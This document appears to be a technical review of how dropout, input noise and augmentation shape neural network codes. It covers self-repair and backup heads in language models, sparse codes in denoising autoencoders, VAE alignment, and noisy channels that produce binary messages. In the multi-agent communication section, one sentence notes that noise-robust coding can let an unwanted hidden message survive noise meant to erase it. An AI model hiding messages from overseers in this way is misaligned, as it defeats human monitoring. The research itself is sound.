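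Suppose two units store four features, and only one feature is present at a time. If the features point along the axes, as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), then deleting a unit either erases the present feature or has no effect. If they lie on the diagonals, deleting one unit leaves half the signal. But with the second unit gone, (1, 1) and (1, −1) produce the same activation in the first, so the decoder outputs both features at half strength. For a feature of size 1 and no biases, the lowest expected squared error in both layouts is p, the probability of deleting each unit. Small details, such as how often features occur together, could therefore determine which layout the network learns. This example doesn't explain why the switch happens near 50%.

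*Superposition and Dropout* also found that features align with the units under strong dropout. Its two-unit models arranged five sparse features as a regular pentagon without dropout, but with dropout they stored at most four, in opposite pairs along the axes.

Alignment would help researchers who try to interpret networks one unit at a time. But BERT and GPT-2 used dropout rates of 0.1, and in the toy models, low rates move features away from the axes. If larger networks behave the same way, dropout at the usual rates makes individual units harder to interpret, even when the layer as a whole stores fewer features.

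### Dropout in language models

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence about larger networks from matched language models trained with and without dropout. They trained BERT, which fills in masked words, at dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. They trained Pythia models, which predict the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights at rates of 0 and 0.3, and also trained the larger one at 0.15. The models had lower losses without dropout, and the larger Pythia model did better at 0.15 than at 0.3.

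Training without dropout can also help models other than transformers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a small LSTM, an older type of language model, reached a best loss of 5.9 without dropout and 6.5 with it.

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily they could change facts stored in the BERT models. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris is the capital of France". They shuffled the objects among facts with the same relation, trained the models to give the false answers, and then tested the edits on held-out phrasings.

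The editing method MEND uses a small extra network to turn an ordinary training gradient into a targeted change in the weights. After enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often on the model without dropout. Another method, ReFT, learns a small change to the hidden activations instead of the weights, and it worked about equally well on both models.

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of each fact, so that a change to the weights may miss some of them. They did not locate or count any copies. The model without dropout was also the better language model, which might itself make it easier to edit. They think ReFT is less sensitive to where a fact is stored because of how it restricts its changes to the activations. ReFT's equal success therefore doesn't rule out multiple copies, but it shows that dropout does not make facts harder to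 change by every method.

Published reports suggest that few current large language models use ordinary dropout in pretraining. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3 and OPT kept dropout in pretraining, while PaLM used it only in later fine-tuning. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) gives Qwen2.5 as an example of a modern model trained at a scale where developers often disable dropout. Some documentation, such as LLaMA's, doesn't list a dropout rate, but that doesn't prove the developer used none. Still, it is unsafe to assume that redundancy or polysemantic units in a current large model come from dropout.

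Dropout may become more common again if developers run short of new text. Xu and colleagues note that computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of natural language data, which makes repeated passes over the same text more likely. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) tested dropout in that setting. In the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, rates of 0.1 and 0.3 substantially improved both the loss and the results on other tasks, but 0.5 was too high. Dropout in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, stopped the loss on unseen text from rising but did little for the other tasks. The advice to leave out dropout therefore applies mainly to models that see each text once.

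Elhoushi and colleagues argue for another form of dropout even in single-pass training. Their method skips whole layers at random, which also saves computation. It worked best when later layers had higher skip rates and all rates fell to zero by the end of training. In a model with 906 million weights, this saved 5% of the training computation with a loss of 1.951, compared with 1.953 for the ordinary model. Stronger noise saved 20% but raised the loss to 1.983. Because this method deletes a whole layer at a time, extra copies of a feature within that layer give no protection, and any useful redundancy has to be spread across layers.

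## Is dropout the reason language models compensate for damaged parts?

When researchers ablate part of a language model, its output often changes less than they expected, because later parts of the model make up for some of the loss. They call this self-repair, and it happens immediately, without further training. Dropout is an obvious possible cause, because it deletes activations at every training step and so favours redundant storage.

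### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The idea comes from work on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Each attention layer in this model contains 12 attention heads. A head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information from the tokens with high weights to the current one. At the end, the model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

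*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced how GPT-2 small picks the missing name in prompts like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. Three attention heads in late layers, called name mover heads, attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the particular name but keeps the information that a name belongs there. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now copied the name. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest effect backup name mover heads. Before the ablation, only four of these behaved much like name movers, while others copied both names or followed the subject of the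 sentence.

They suggested that dropout was responsible, because it would have "optimized for robustness to dysfunctional parts". OpenAI trained GPT-2 with a dropout rate of 0.1, and the theory lends the idea some support. In the earlier example with two identical inputs and a drop probability of 0.5, using both copies equally reduces the expected loss from 1/2 to 1/3. A backup that switches on only when the first copy is missing would reduce it further, to 1/4, because the output would be exactly right unless dropout deleted both copies. This requires a later component that can detect when the first copy is missing, which a deep network could have.

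However, dropout in GPT-2 deletes individual numbers rather than whole heads. Common implementations also apply it to the attention weights, so a head that copies a name from one earlier token would lose it on about one training pass in ten. This is closer to what Wang and colleagues did. They did not test the explanation on a model trained without dropout.

### The same effect without dropout

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model was trained without any form of dropout, including the form that skips whole layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They then used resample ablation on one layer at a time, replacing the layer's output with the output it produced on a different prompt, and repeated this with 15 alternative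 prompts.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the missing output, but the total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers.

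In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its heads. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer had added 2 to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.6. The compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a straight-line fit to the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from the feed-forward layers.

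McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which disproves the claim that self-repair requires dropout. They concluded that they had disproved the dropout hypothesis altogether, but their result doesn't show whether dropout created or strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2.

They also conjectured that if gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, the network would benefit from being robust to such failures even without injected noise. They did not test this "natural dropout" explanation.

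### How much of the damage is repaired, and how

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

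Many heads in the later layers of all these models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head. Part of the self-repair comes from layer normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream shrinks the stream, so the division leaves everything else larger. If the size falls by 2%, a logit lead of 10 grows by about 0.2. This rescaling requires no spare components, and Rushing and Nanda estimated that it makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough indication because some ratios were so extreme that they had to cap each one between 0 and 100%.

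Another part of the compensation comes from neurons (individual units in the feed-forward layers) that normally oppose the ablated head. Suppose a head raises a logit by 1 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. For one head in Llama-7B, the most important of the layer's 11,008 neurons often made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. The neurons that did this varied from prompt to prompt.

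Attention heads can oppose earlier heads too. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of a word if earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", the head suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, this head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the self-repair because they had less to suppress. This suppression lowers the model's loss on ordinary text, so it is useful even when no component is missing.

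Backup heads work differently. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output makes the backup heads attend less to the name, and that ablating the name movers removes this inhibition. Rushing and Nanda found that backup heads copy names on other kinds of text even when nothing has been ablated. They suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it cancels the signal that it still needs doing. This would explain backup heads without dropout. It probably doesn't apply to every head, because heads for some basic tasks, such as looking up the previous token, did not seem to have backups.

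### Which of these models had dropout

| Model | Dropout in pretraining | Self-repair observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 0.1 | Backup heads and copy suppression (in the small model); repair of single heads |
| Chinchilla 7B | none | Repair of whole layers |
| Pythia, 160 million to 1 billion weights | none | Repair of single heads |
| Llama-7B | none reported | Repair of single heads |

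Self-repair therefore occurs with and without dropout, but the table can't show how much dropout adds, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and architecture. For example, McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia than in GPT-2. Dropout might strengthen copy suppression in GPT-2, but the cause could also be that GPT-2, unlike Pythia, uses the same matrix of weights to read tokens and to score them.

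### Evidence from 2026

More recent work questions whether anything switches on after an ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models from different families whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed their activations gradually. A dose of 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for a true and a false statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. They found that the contribution of a typical later component followed a straight line:

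contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Suppose the baseline is 0.1 and the slope is −0.5. The component contributes −0.4 in the intact model, 0.1 at dose 0 and 0.6 at dose −1. An experimenter who compares only the first and last values would think a reserve had switched on, although the component follows the same rule at every dose. A true reserve's contribution would stay flat until the signal was weak enough, then rise.

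Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task also responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect in their main experiments, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. The two figures come from different interventions, and replacing an activation with its value for the opposite answer does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

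If Ahmad and colleagues are right, much of self-repair comes from releasing an opposition that was always active, so a model could develop it without ever being trained with missing parts. But the evidence comes from two simple tasks, and dropout could still affect how strong the opposition is.

Dropout might even reduce one form of opposition between layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added to the residual stream. When they removed the earlier layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer often partly replaced what was missing. The other two families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, did not show the reversal in normal operation. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be because both designs include dropout, but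 the evidence is a correlation, and the two families differ from the others in many other ways. They also caution that the replacement may be separate from the reversal.

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied recovery from damaged inputs, which they consider related to but distinct from self-repair. They trained small transformers on clean number sequences and then corrupted some of the numbers at test time. The larger model still predicted the next number correctly half the time when 40% of the entries were wrong. Disabling the learned attention patterns of as many as all eight heads in one layer changed its accuracy little on average. Although the training sequences were clean, both small models used a dropout rate of 0.1, so their robustness is not evidence that such recovery develops without noise.

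Garg and Beck also show that training on damage can make a network more tolerant of it. After further training on sequences with half of the entries corrupted, the larger model reached the same 50% accuracy with 90% of entries corrupted, and it lost almost no accuracy on clean sequences. Dropout might similarly add to self-repair that would exist without it.

### The missing experiment

Dropout is not necessary for self-repair, but none of these studies measures self-repair in networks that differ only in their dropout rate. Liu and colleagues released matched Pythia models trained with and without dropout, which would be suitable for this comparison.

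An experimenter could ablate every head in each model on the same text and measure self-repair as Rushing and Nanda did. The heads of separately trained models do not correspond one to one, so the experimenter would have to compare groups of heads with similar direct effects. Repeating the measurements with the normalisation factor held fixed would separate the effect of normalisation from the responses of later components. The models with dropout also predict text less well, so the experimenter should include an earlier checkpoint of the dropout-free model with the same loss. Ideally, each dropout rate would have several training runs, because self-repair is so variable. If the repaired share still rose with the dropout rate, dropout would be a contributing cause.

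The kind of repair that increased would also matter, because more backup heads would fit the idea that dropout creates spare copies, but stronger opposing neurons would need another explanation.

### What self-repair does to ablation results

Because of self-repair, a small drop in performance after ablating a component is ambiguous. The component may have done little, or it may have done a lot and other components made up for it. GPT-2's three name mover heads would look almost irrelevant to the name task if judged only by the 5% drop.

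Compensation can also hide parts of a mechanism. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 heads that kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when every other head was ablated. They then searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. For some groups, the resulting logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The full model could therefore do the task in ways that their circuit didn't include.

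Ablations remain useful because the repair is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so ablation usually still identifies the important ones, although it can misclassify borderline cases. Researchers can compare direct and total effects, or ablate suspected backups together with the main component. Rushing and Nanda also recommend either freezing the normalisation factor or avoiding zero ablation, which can change the size of the residual stream most. Ahmad and colleagues' results support testing several doses, because a standard ablation amounts to a different dose on every prompt.

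If a network keeps working after an ablation, that alone is not evidence that dropout caused it to store spare copies, because networks trained without dropout also keep working.

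## What codes do networks form when their inputs or hidden layers are noisy?

A layer's code is the pattern of activations that represents an input. Dropout deletes units, so it favours codes that keep copies of the same information. Noise that shifts values up or down can instead leave most units silent, align the code with particular axes, or push activations so far apart that they work as bits. The effect depends on where the noise enters and on the shape of the function it passes through next.

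### Sparse codes from noisy inputs

Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, trained denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct clean inputs from copies with added Gaussian noise. Their networks had a single hidden layer of ReLU units, and the data came from the 50,000 small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. The main network had 10,000 hidden units. Its input was 256 numbers per photograph, computed by another image network to imitate a layer deep inside a larger model.

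With more noise, the code became sparser, meaning that fewer units were active on any one input, although the loss contained no penalty on activity. No unit was permanently off ("dead"), so different inputs activated different small groups of units.

Bishop's small-noise penalty on slopes does not predict this sparsity, and Bricken and colleagues report that adding the penalty directly fails to produce it. A likely reason is that a small change to a ReLU unit's bias leaves its slope unchanged. Switching the unit off would reduce the penalty, but gradient descent responds only to the effects of small changes, so the penalty never pushes a bias down.

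Real noise reaches across the threshold. Suppose a unit's input would be z without noise, and the noise arriving at the unit has standard deviation s. The ReLU cuts off the negative part of the bell curve, so the unit's average output rises by

s × φ(z/s) − |z| × Φ(−|z|/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(−a) is the probability of a draw below −a. The table gives this shift for three resting inputs, together with the average squared change in the unit's output.

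| Input without noise | Average shift | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| −2s (off) | 0.0085s | 0.006s² |
| 0 (at the threshold) | 0.40s | 0.50s² |
| +2s (on) | 0.0085s | 0.96s² |

At the threshold, half of the draws get through, and the other half don't cancel them. At −2s, only about 2% get through.

To see what this does to training, let r be the error of one output without noise and ξ the disturbance that the noise adds to that output. Then

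expected squared error = r² − 2r × average of ξ + average of ξ²

The disturbance ξ is the sum of the changes in all hidden units, each multiplied by that unit's outgoing weight. Bricken and colleagues infer three pressures on the network from this expression.

The average of ξ depends on the shifts in the middle column, which are small only for units far from the threshold. This favours a wide margin, with each unit clearly on or clearly off. The argument is somewhat loose because the term can be positive or negative, depending on the sign of r.

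The average of ξ² includes each unit's own squared change. A unit at +2s passes on more than 160 times as much of this disturbance as a unit at −2s, so keeping a unit off lowers the loss unless its output is needed.

The average of ξ² also contains a product for every pair of units. Two units with similar incoming weights receive nearly the same noise, and the sum of two identical errors has four times the variance of one, compared with twice for independent errors. This favours specialised units that respond to different parts of the input. It also explains why copying a feature doesn't help against input noise, which affects every copy in the same way.

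Together, the pressures favour a unit whose pre-activation is well below zero on most inputs and far above it on a few. The trained units roughly fit this profile, and their biases became more negative and their positive tails longer as the noise increased. The biases of all 10,000 units converged on nearly the same value. When Bricken and colleagues replaced them with a single shared value, sparsity and performance barely changed.

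The evidence that weights specialise comes mostly from looking at them. In networks trained on raw pixels with moderate noise, many units responded to small striped patches or to a spot with a contrasting surround, much like cells in the eye and the visual cortex. Bricken and colleagues compared these patterns with biology only by eye, and the standard measures they tried did not capture the specialisation. They did confirm that noise caused less correlated changes in activations when networks had been trained with more noise.

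One result doesn't fit their explanation well. When trained by plain gradient descent with large batches or small steps, networks with the 256-number inputs reached the same training loss with about half of their units active. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a large batch averages the noise away. But averaging removes only the fluctuations in the gradient, while the three pressures are part of the expected loss and so remain at any batch size. More likely, this easy dataset allows both a dense and a sparse solution, and larger fluctuations help training reach the sparse one. On raw pixels, even full-batch training produced sparse networks.

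Noise inside the hidden layer can also favour sparsity if it grows with the activation. Poole and colleagues considered Gaussian noise whose variance equals each unit's activation h. With a linear output layer, this noise adds h times the squared outgoing weights to the loss, which directly penalises activity. Pretraining with this kind of noise gave only a small practical gain, with 143 errors on digits compared with 145 for input noise alone.

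### What remains after the noise is removed

Bricken and colleagues trained their networks with noise for 800 passes through the data, then reduced the noise to zero over the next 800. The share of active units hardly changed on the reconstruction task, probably because a ReLU unit passes no gradient on inputs that leave it off, so training without noise does little to switch it back on.

The lasting sparsity was harmless or mildly useful in most of their experiments. In a one-layer classifier, weak noise reduced the share of active neurons from 66% to 45%. After the noise was removed, accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 93.4% for a network trained without noise. They also trained small three-layer GPT-2-style language models, adding noise before each feed-forward layer for the first 200,000 of 1.7 million steps. At a noise level of 3, the shares of active neurons in the three layers ended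 at 6%, 2% and 14%, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% without noise. The loss on unseen text was 3.011, slightly better than the noise-free model's 3.048. Only the strongest noise, at level 8, made the loss clearly worse.

AlexNet, an older image classifier, was the exception. Noise on its input pixels early in training did harm that lasted after the noise was removed. After 2,000 clean passes, it reached perfect accuracy on the training images but only 54% to 65% on new ones, compared with 82% when trained without noise. Many of its units had died, but switching to an optimiser that kept them alive did not restore the accuracy. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, are the cause.

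The effect can also disappear if the network can avoid the noise. When Bricken and colleagues added noise only before a later layer, the earlier layers learned to produce very large activations, which made the noise small by comparison.

Noise may make a code sparse without giving each unit a single meaning. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that noise can leave one unit representing several unrelated features even when there are enough units for all of them. Random starting weights sometimes assign two features to the same unit, and noise or a sparsity penalty can then preserve the arrangement. Shi and colleagues note that the proof covers simplified models, although the effect has also appeared in trained ones.

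### How variational autoencoders line up their codes

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has noise in the code itself. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every coordinate of the code. The program draws a random point from these bell curves, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that point. Reconstruction error alone would drive the variances to zero, so the loss has a second part that prevents this:

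½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

The logarithm puts a price on precision. Once a variance is small, each further halving adds about 0.35 to the loss.

VAEs often learn codes whose coordinates correspond to separate properties of the data. With pictures of faces, one coordinate might control the angle of the head and another the hair length. The idealised theory doesn't explain this, because rotating the whole code and undoing the rotation in the decoder would give an equally good model.

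Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the alignment to the usual practice of drawing the noise independently for each coordinate. Engineers probably chose this because it made computation easier, which is why the title says "by Accident".

The argument starts from the fact that a decoder is nearly linear over short distances. A small move along coordinate j shifts the output along some vector cⱼ, so independent noise adds this much to the expected squared error:

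Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖cⱼ‖²

If the second part of the loss is held at a given value, the product of the variances is fixed. The error is then smallest when the coordinates that affect the output most are the most precise, so that σⱼ²‖cⱼ‖² is the same for every coordinate. This minimum error depends on the product of the lengths of the vectors cⱼ.

Rotating the code changes these vectors but not the volume of the box they span. For a fixed volume, the product of the edge lengths is smallest when the edges meet at right angles. The loss therefore favours a decoder that is locally orthogonal, meaning that small moves along different coordinates change the output in perpendicular directions.

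Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a code of two coordinates whose vectors are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1). Their squared lengths are 50 and 3. If the product of the two variances must equal 1, the error is lowest, at 24.5, when the first variance is about 0.24 and the second about 4.1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes the squared lengths 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the lowest possible error to 52.4, although the decoder can still produce the same outputs. The original vectors are not quite perpendicular, and rotating the code to make them perpendicular lowers the error to 23.2.

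Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in a dataset, starting with the one along which the data varies most. When the decoder is linear, the code that VAE training favors lines up with those directions. When the decoder is nonlinear, the same alignment holds locally, around each input.

This preference is the opposite of dropout's in a linear network, where the penalty is smallest when all units carry equal shares. They differ because a VAE's encoder can set the noise separately for each coordinate. If every coordinate had the same fixed variance, the noise would be isotropic and favour no particular axes.

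To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained a VAE whose noise could be correlated between coordinates, which restores the symmetry. They measured how far each decoder was from local orthogonality, where 0 is ideal. On dSprites, a set of pictures of simple shapes, a VAE with extra weight on the second part of its loss scored 0.76 with independent noise and 1.73 with correlated noise. An ordinary autoencoder scored 1.62 and a random decoder 1.86. The gap was smaller on handwritten digits, where a standard VAE scored 1.59 and the version with correlated noise scored 1.93. The two versions differ in little besides the form of the noise, so the comparison is good evidence for the proposed cause.

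The alignment is useful when the properties of interest differ in how much they affect the data. On dSprites, networks trained with independent noise scored 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well single coordinates captured single properties, compared with 0.12 for correlated noise. But if two properties affect the output equally strongly, their vectors have the same length and stay perpendicular under any rotation, so the noise cannot separate them. The alignment remains when the noise is turned off after training, because it is stored in the weights.

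### Codes that turn into bits

A ReLU is flat on one side, and noise drives units there. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and is nearly flat at both ends, so noise can drive units to either end.

Salakhutdinov and Hinton, in *Semantic Hashing* (2007), used this effect to search large document collections. They trained an autoencoder to compress each document's word counts into a short code. They wanted every code unit to output 0 or 1 so that the code could serve as a memory address. Similar documents would then have nearby addresses. During the final stage of training, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each code unit's input.

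If a code unit's input is 0, noise of one standard deviation changes its output from 0.5 to either 0.02 or 0.98, so the unit can't reliably transmit intermediate values. If the input is 12, the same noise leaves the output at 0.9997 or higher. The network can therefore transmit information reliably by making the code units' inputs strongly positive or strongly negative. This again overcomes the noise by enlarging the signal, but the logistic function caps the output, so the larger inputs push it close to 0 or 1.

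After this training, most code units had outputs close to 0 or 1. Salakhutdinov and Hinton then removed the noise and rounded the outputs, using a threshold of 0.1 because more values lay near 0. They had also tried penalising intermediate values directly, but noise worked better. Shortlisting documents with the codes and then ranking them by a standard word-count method gave more accurate search results than the word-count method alone.

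Unusually, each document kept the same noise values throughout training, because their optimiser needed a stable loss. They warned that a network could fit these particular values, but considered this impossible when the values far outnumber the weights. Their smaller collection seems not to have met that condition. With 11,314 training documents and 128 code units, there were about 1.4 million noise values, while a network with the layer sizes in their diagram has about 2.6 million weights. They saw slight overfitting on this collection and none on the larger one, although a small collection can cause overfitting by itself.

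Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same principle to messages between neural networks trained as agents to earn a shared reward. In one task, based on a riddle, a warden takes a random prisoner each day to a room with a light switch. The prisoners go free if one of them correctly announces that all have been there. They can communicate only through the switch, so each message is a single bit.

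A protocol of one-bit messages is hard to learn because a bit has no gradient. During training, Foerster and colleagues let the agents send a continuous number m, added Gaussian noise and passed the result through the logistic function. After training, the message was 1 if m was above zero and 0 otherwise. Without noise, the learned values of m clustered around the middle, where a hard threshold loses the most information, but with noise they split into two groups. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 was essential for good performance in most experiments.

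The amount of noise determines how many different messages the channel can carry. The useful range of the logistic function is about 10 wide, and Foerster and colleagues estimate that values must be about six standard deviations apart to be reliable. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the spacing is 3 and four values fit. With a standard deviation of 2, the spacing is 12, so only values at opposite ends of the range can be told apart, and only roughly.

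In a second task, each agent saw a handwritten digit and had to tell its partner which one it was. Four one-bit messages are enough to distinguish ten digits. When the agents could send four messages, a noise level of 0.5 in training was sufficient for them to do at least as well with hard bits as they had in training. When they could send only one, they could earn more reward by packing several values into it, and noise of 0.5 was low enough to allow this. Thresholding the message to a hard bit then removed the extra values, and the agents kept only about 70% of their training performance.

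Whether the code survives a change from noise to hard bits therefore depends on the task as well as the noise. Weak noise is enough if the agents gain nothing from sending more than one bit. Otherwise, the noise has to be strong enough to block everything beyond that bit. Later papers reused the method. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021), for example, set the noise at 0.5 and also switched to hard symbols for testing. The tendency to form codes that withstand noise can also help an unwanted hidden message survive noise meant to erase it.

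*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) uses a similar design to train language models that reason in text. It replaces the usual reasoning tokens with weighted mixtures of tokens and adds noise to them so that the model explores different lines of reasoning. The best results came from training on these noisy mixtures and using ordinary tokens afterwards. The model could already handle ordinary tokens from its pretraining, so this result does not prove that the noise pushed the mixtures towards single tokens.

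### Noisy activations and inputs in transformers

Transformer training uses noise in several places. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) describes NEFTune, a method that adds random numbers to the input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) when a model is fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the clearest recent example of a network depending on noise, the noise is in the activation function.

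In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) wanted language models whose units output many exact zeros, because a program can skip the computations that use them. ReLU gives zeros but trains less well than SILU, a smooth function equal to x times the logistic of x. For an input of −1, ReLU outputs 0 and SILU outputs about −0.27. Lomeli and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights in which each unit with a negative input used one of the two functions at random.

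The larger model had a loss of 1.999 on unseen text when it kept choosing randomly between ReLU and SILU at test time. When it used ReLU every time, the loss rose to 2.889, although ReLU had been one of the two options throughout training. A probable cause is that removing the randomness also changed the units' average output. With equal odds, a unit with an input of −1 outputs about −0.13 on average during training, but always 0 with ReLU. These shifts don't cancel across thousands of units. Dropout avoids the problem by rescaling activations. The closest equivalent here would be to use half of SILU, but the units would then lose the exact zeros that ReLU produces.

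Training with ReLU alone for the last 5% of steps solved the problem. The loss with ReLU fell to 2.002, which was better than the 2.043 of a model trained with ReLU from the start but slightly worse than SiLU's 1.974. In some settings more than 90% of the activations were zero, and at 90% the model ran about 1.65 times as fast on an ordinary processor. The final stage also reversed the model's dependence on the random choice, so switching it back on now raised the loss to 2.306.

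Noise on the inputs can cause a failure that rescaling can't fix, because it can change which answer is best. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained transformers on strings of bits with random errors and tested whether they had learned the correct rule for error-free strings. The transformers learned several parity rules (whether the number of ones is odd) and majority rules, on which older LSTM networks failed even with modest noise. The transformers usually failed on random rules that depend on a few of the bits, especially when the best rule for noisy strings was less sensitive to single-bit changes than the correct rule.

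Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is "yes" only if three bits are all 1, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and noise flips each with probability 0.25. If the network receives three ones, the chance that all three were originally 1 is 0.75³, or 42%, so "no" is still the better guess. The most accurate rule for noisy strings is therefore to answer "no" every time, which is wrong for a clean string of three ones. If the correct answer is instead the parity of the three bits, the parity of the noisy bits matches it 56% of the time, so the best rule under noise is also the correct rule without it.

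## When does data augmentation teach the network an artefact?

Data augmentation trains a network to ignore certain differences between inputs, but it also changes the statistics of the training data, such as how large objects look. A network can adapt to those changes as easily as it learns to ignore the intended differences. It then learns an artefact, a regularity that comes from the augmentation program rather than from the data.

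### Objects that look larger in training

Image classifiers commonly train on random resized crops. For each photograph, the program picks a random rectangle that covers between 8% and 100% of the area and resizes it to a fixed size, often 224 × 224 pixels. For testing, engineers usually shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keep the central 224 × 224 pixels.

As Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, pointed out, the same object therefore looks larger in training than in testing. Suppose a dog is a fifth as wide as a square photograph. In testing, it is about 51 pixels wide. A training crop that covers a quarter of the area is half as wide as the photograph, so the dog fills two fifths of the crop, or about 90 pixels. In general,

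size in testing ÷ size in training = σ × 256/224

where σ is the width of the crop as a fraction of the photograph's width. Averaged over the random crops, this ratio is about 0.8.

Convolutional networks have no built-in way to treat large and small copies of an object alike, so a difference in object size between training and test images lowers accuracy. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, was trained on 224-pixel crops and scored 77.0% on ImageNet with test images of that size, but 78.4% with 288-pixel images, which make objects look larger. Still larger images gave the last layers activations whose statistics differed from those in training, and accuracy fell to 76.6% at 448 pixels. Briefly retraining only those layers raised the best score to 79.0%, at 384 pixels.

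Larger test images also contain more detail, which could explain the gain by itself. To check this, Touvron and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on random crops of a fixed size. Its accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, from 74.6% at 224 pixels to 75.2% at 256, compared with 1.4 points for the first network. The enlargement therefore seems to account for somewhat more than half of the gain. But the network trained on fixed-size crops was less accurate overall, so random resized crops were worth using despite the mismatch.

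Standard training programs still have the mismatch. *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems* (2025) uses it deliberately, training convolutional networks on smaller crops so that they work better on small test images, which take less compute. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them like tokens, usually run at the size they trained on, and larger test images help them little. In *Spread Too Thin* (2026), a vision transformer scored 81.2% at its training size of 224 pixels, at most 81.3% at 320 and at most 77.7% at 448. The larger image has more patches, which dilutes the model's attention, and this dilution probably outweighs any benefit from better-matched object sizes.

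Engineers may not know which crop distribution they are using. Chou (2026) found in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* that the standard TensorFlow program samples the crop's height uniformly, while the original method and the PyTorch version sample its area uniformly. TensorFlow therefore produces too many small crops. With a minimum area of 5%, about 12% of square crops from a square photograph cover less than a tenth of it, compared with 5% in PyTorch. The TensorFlow code had stayed essentially unchanged for nine years.

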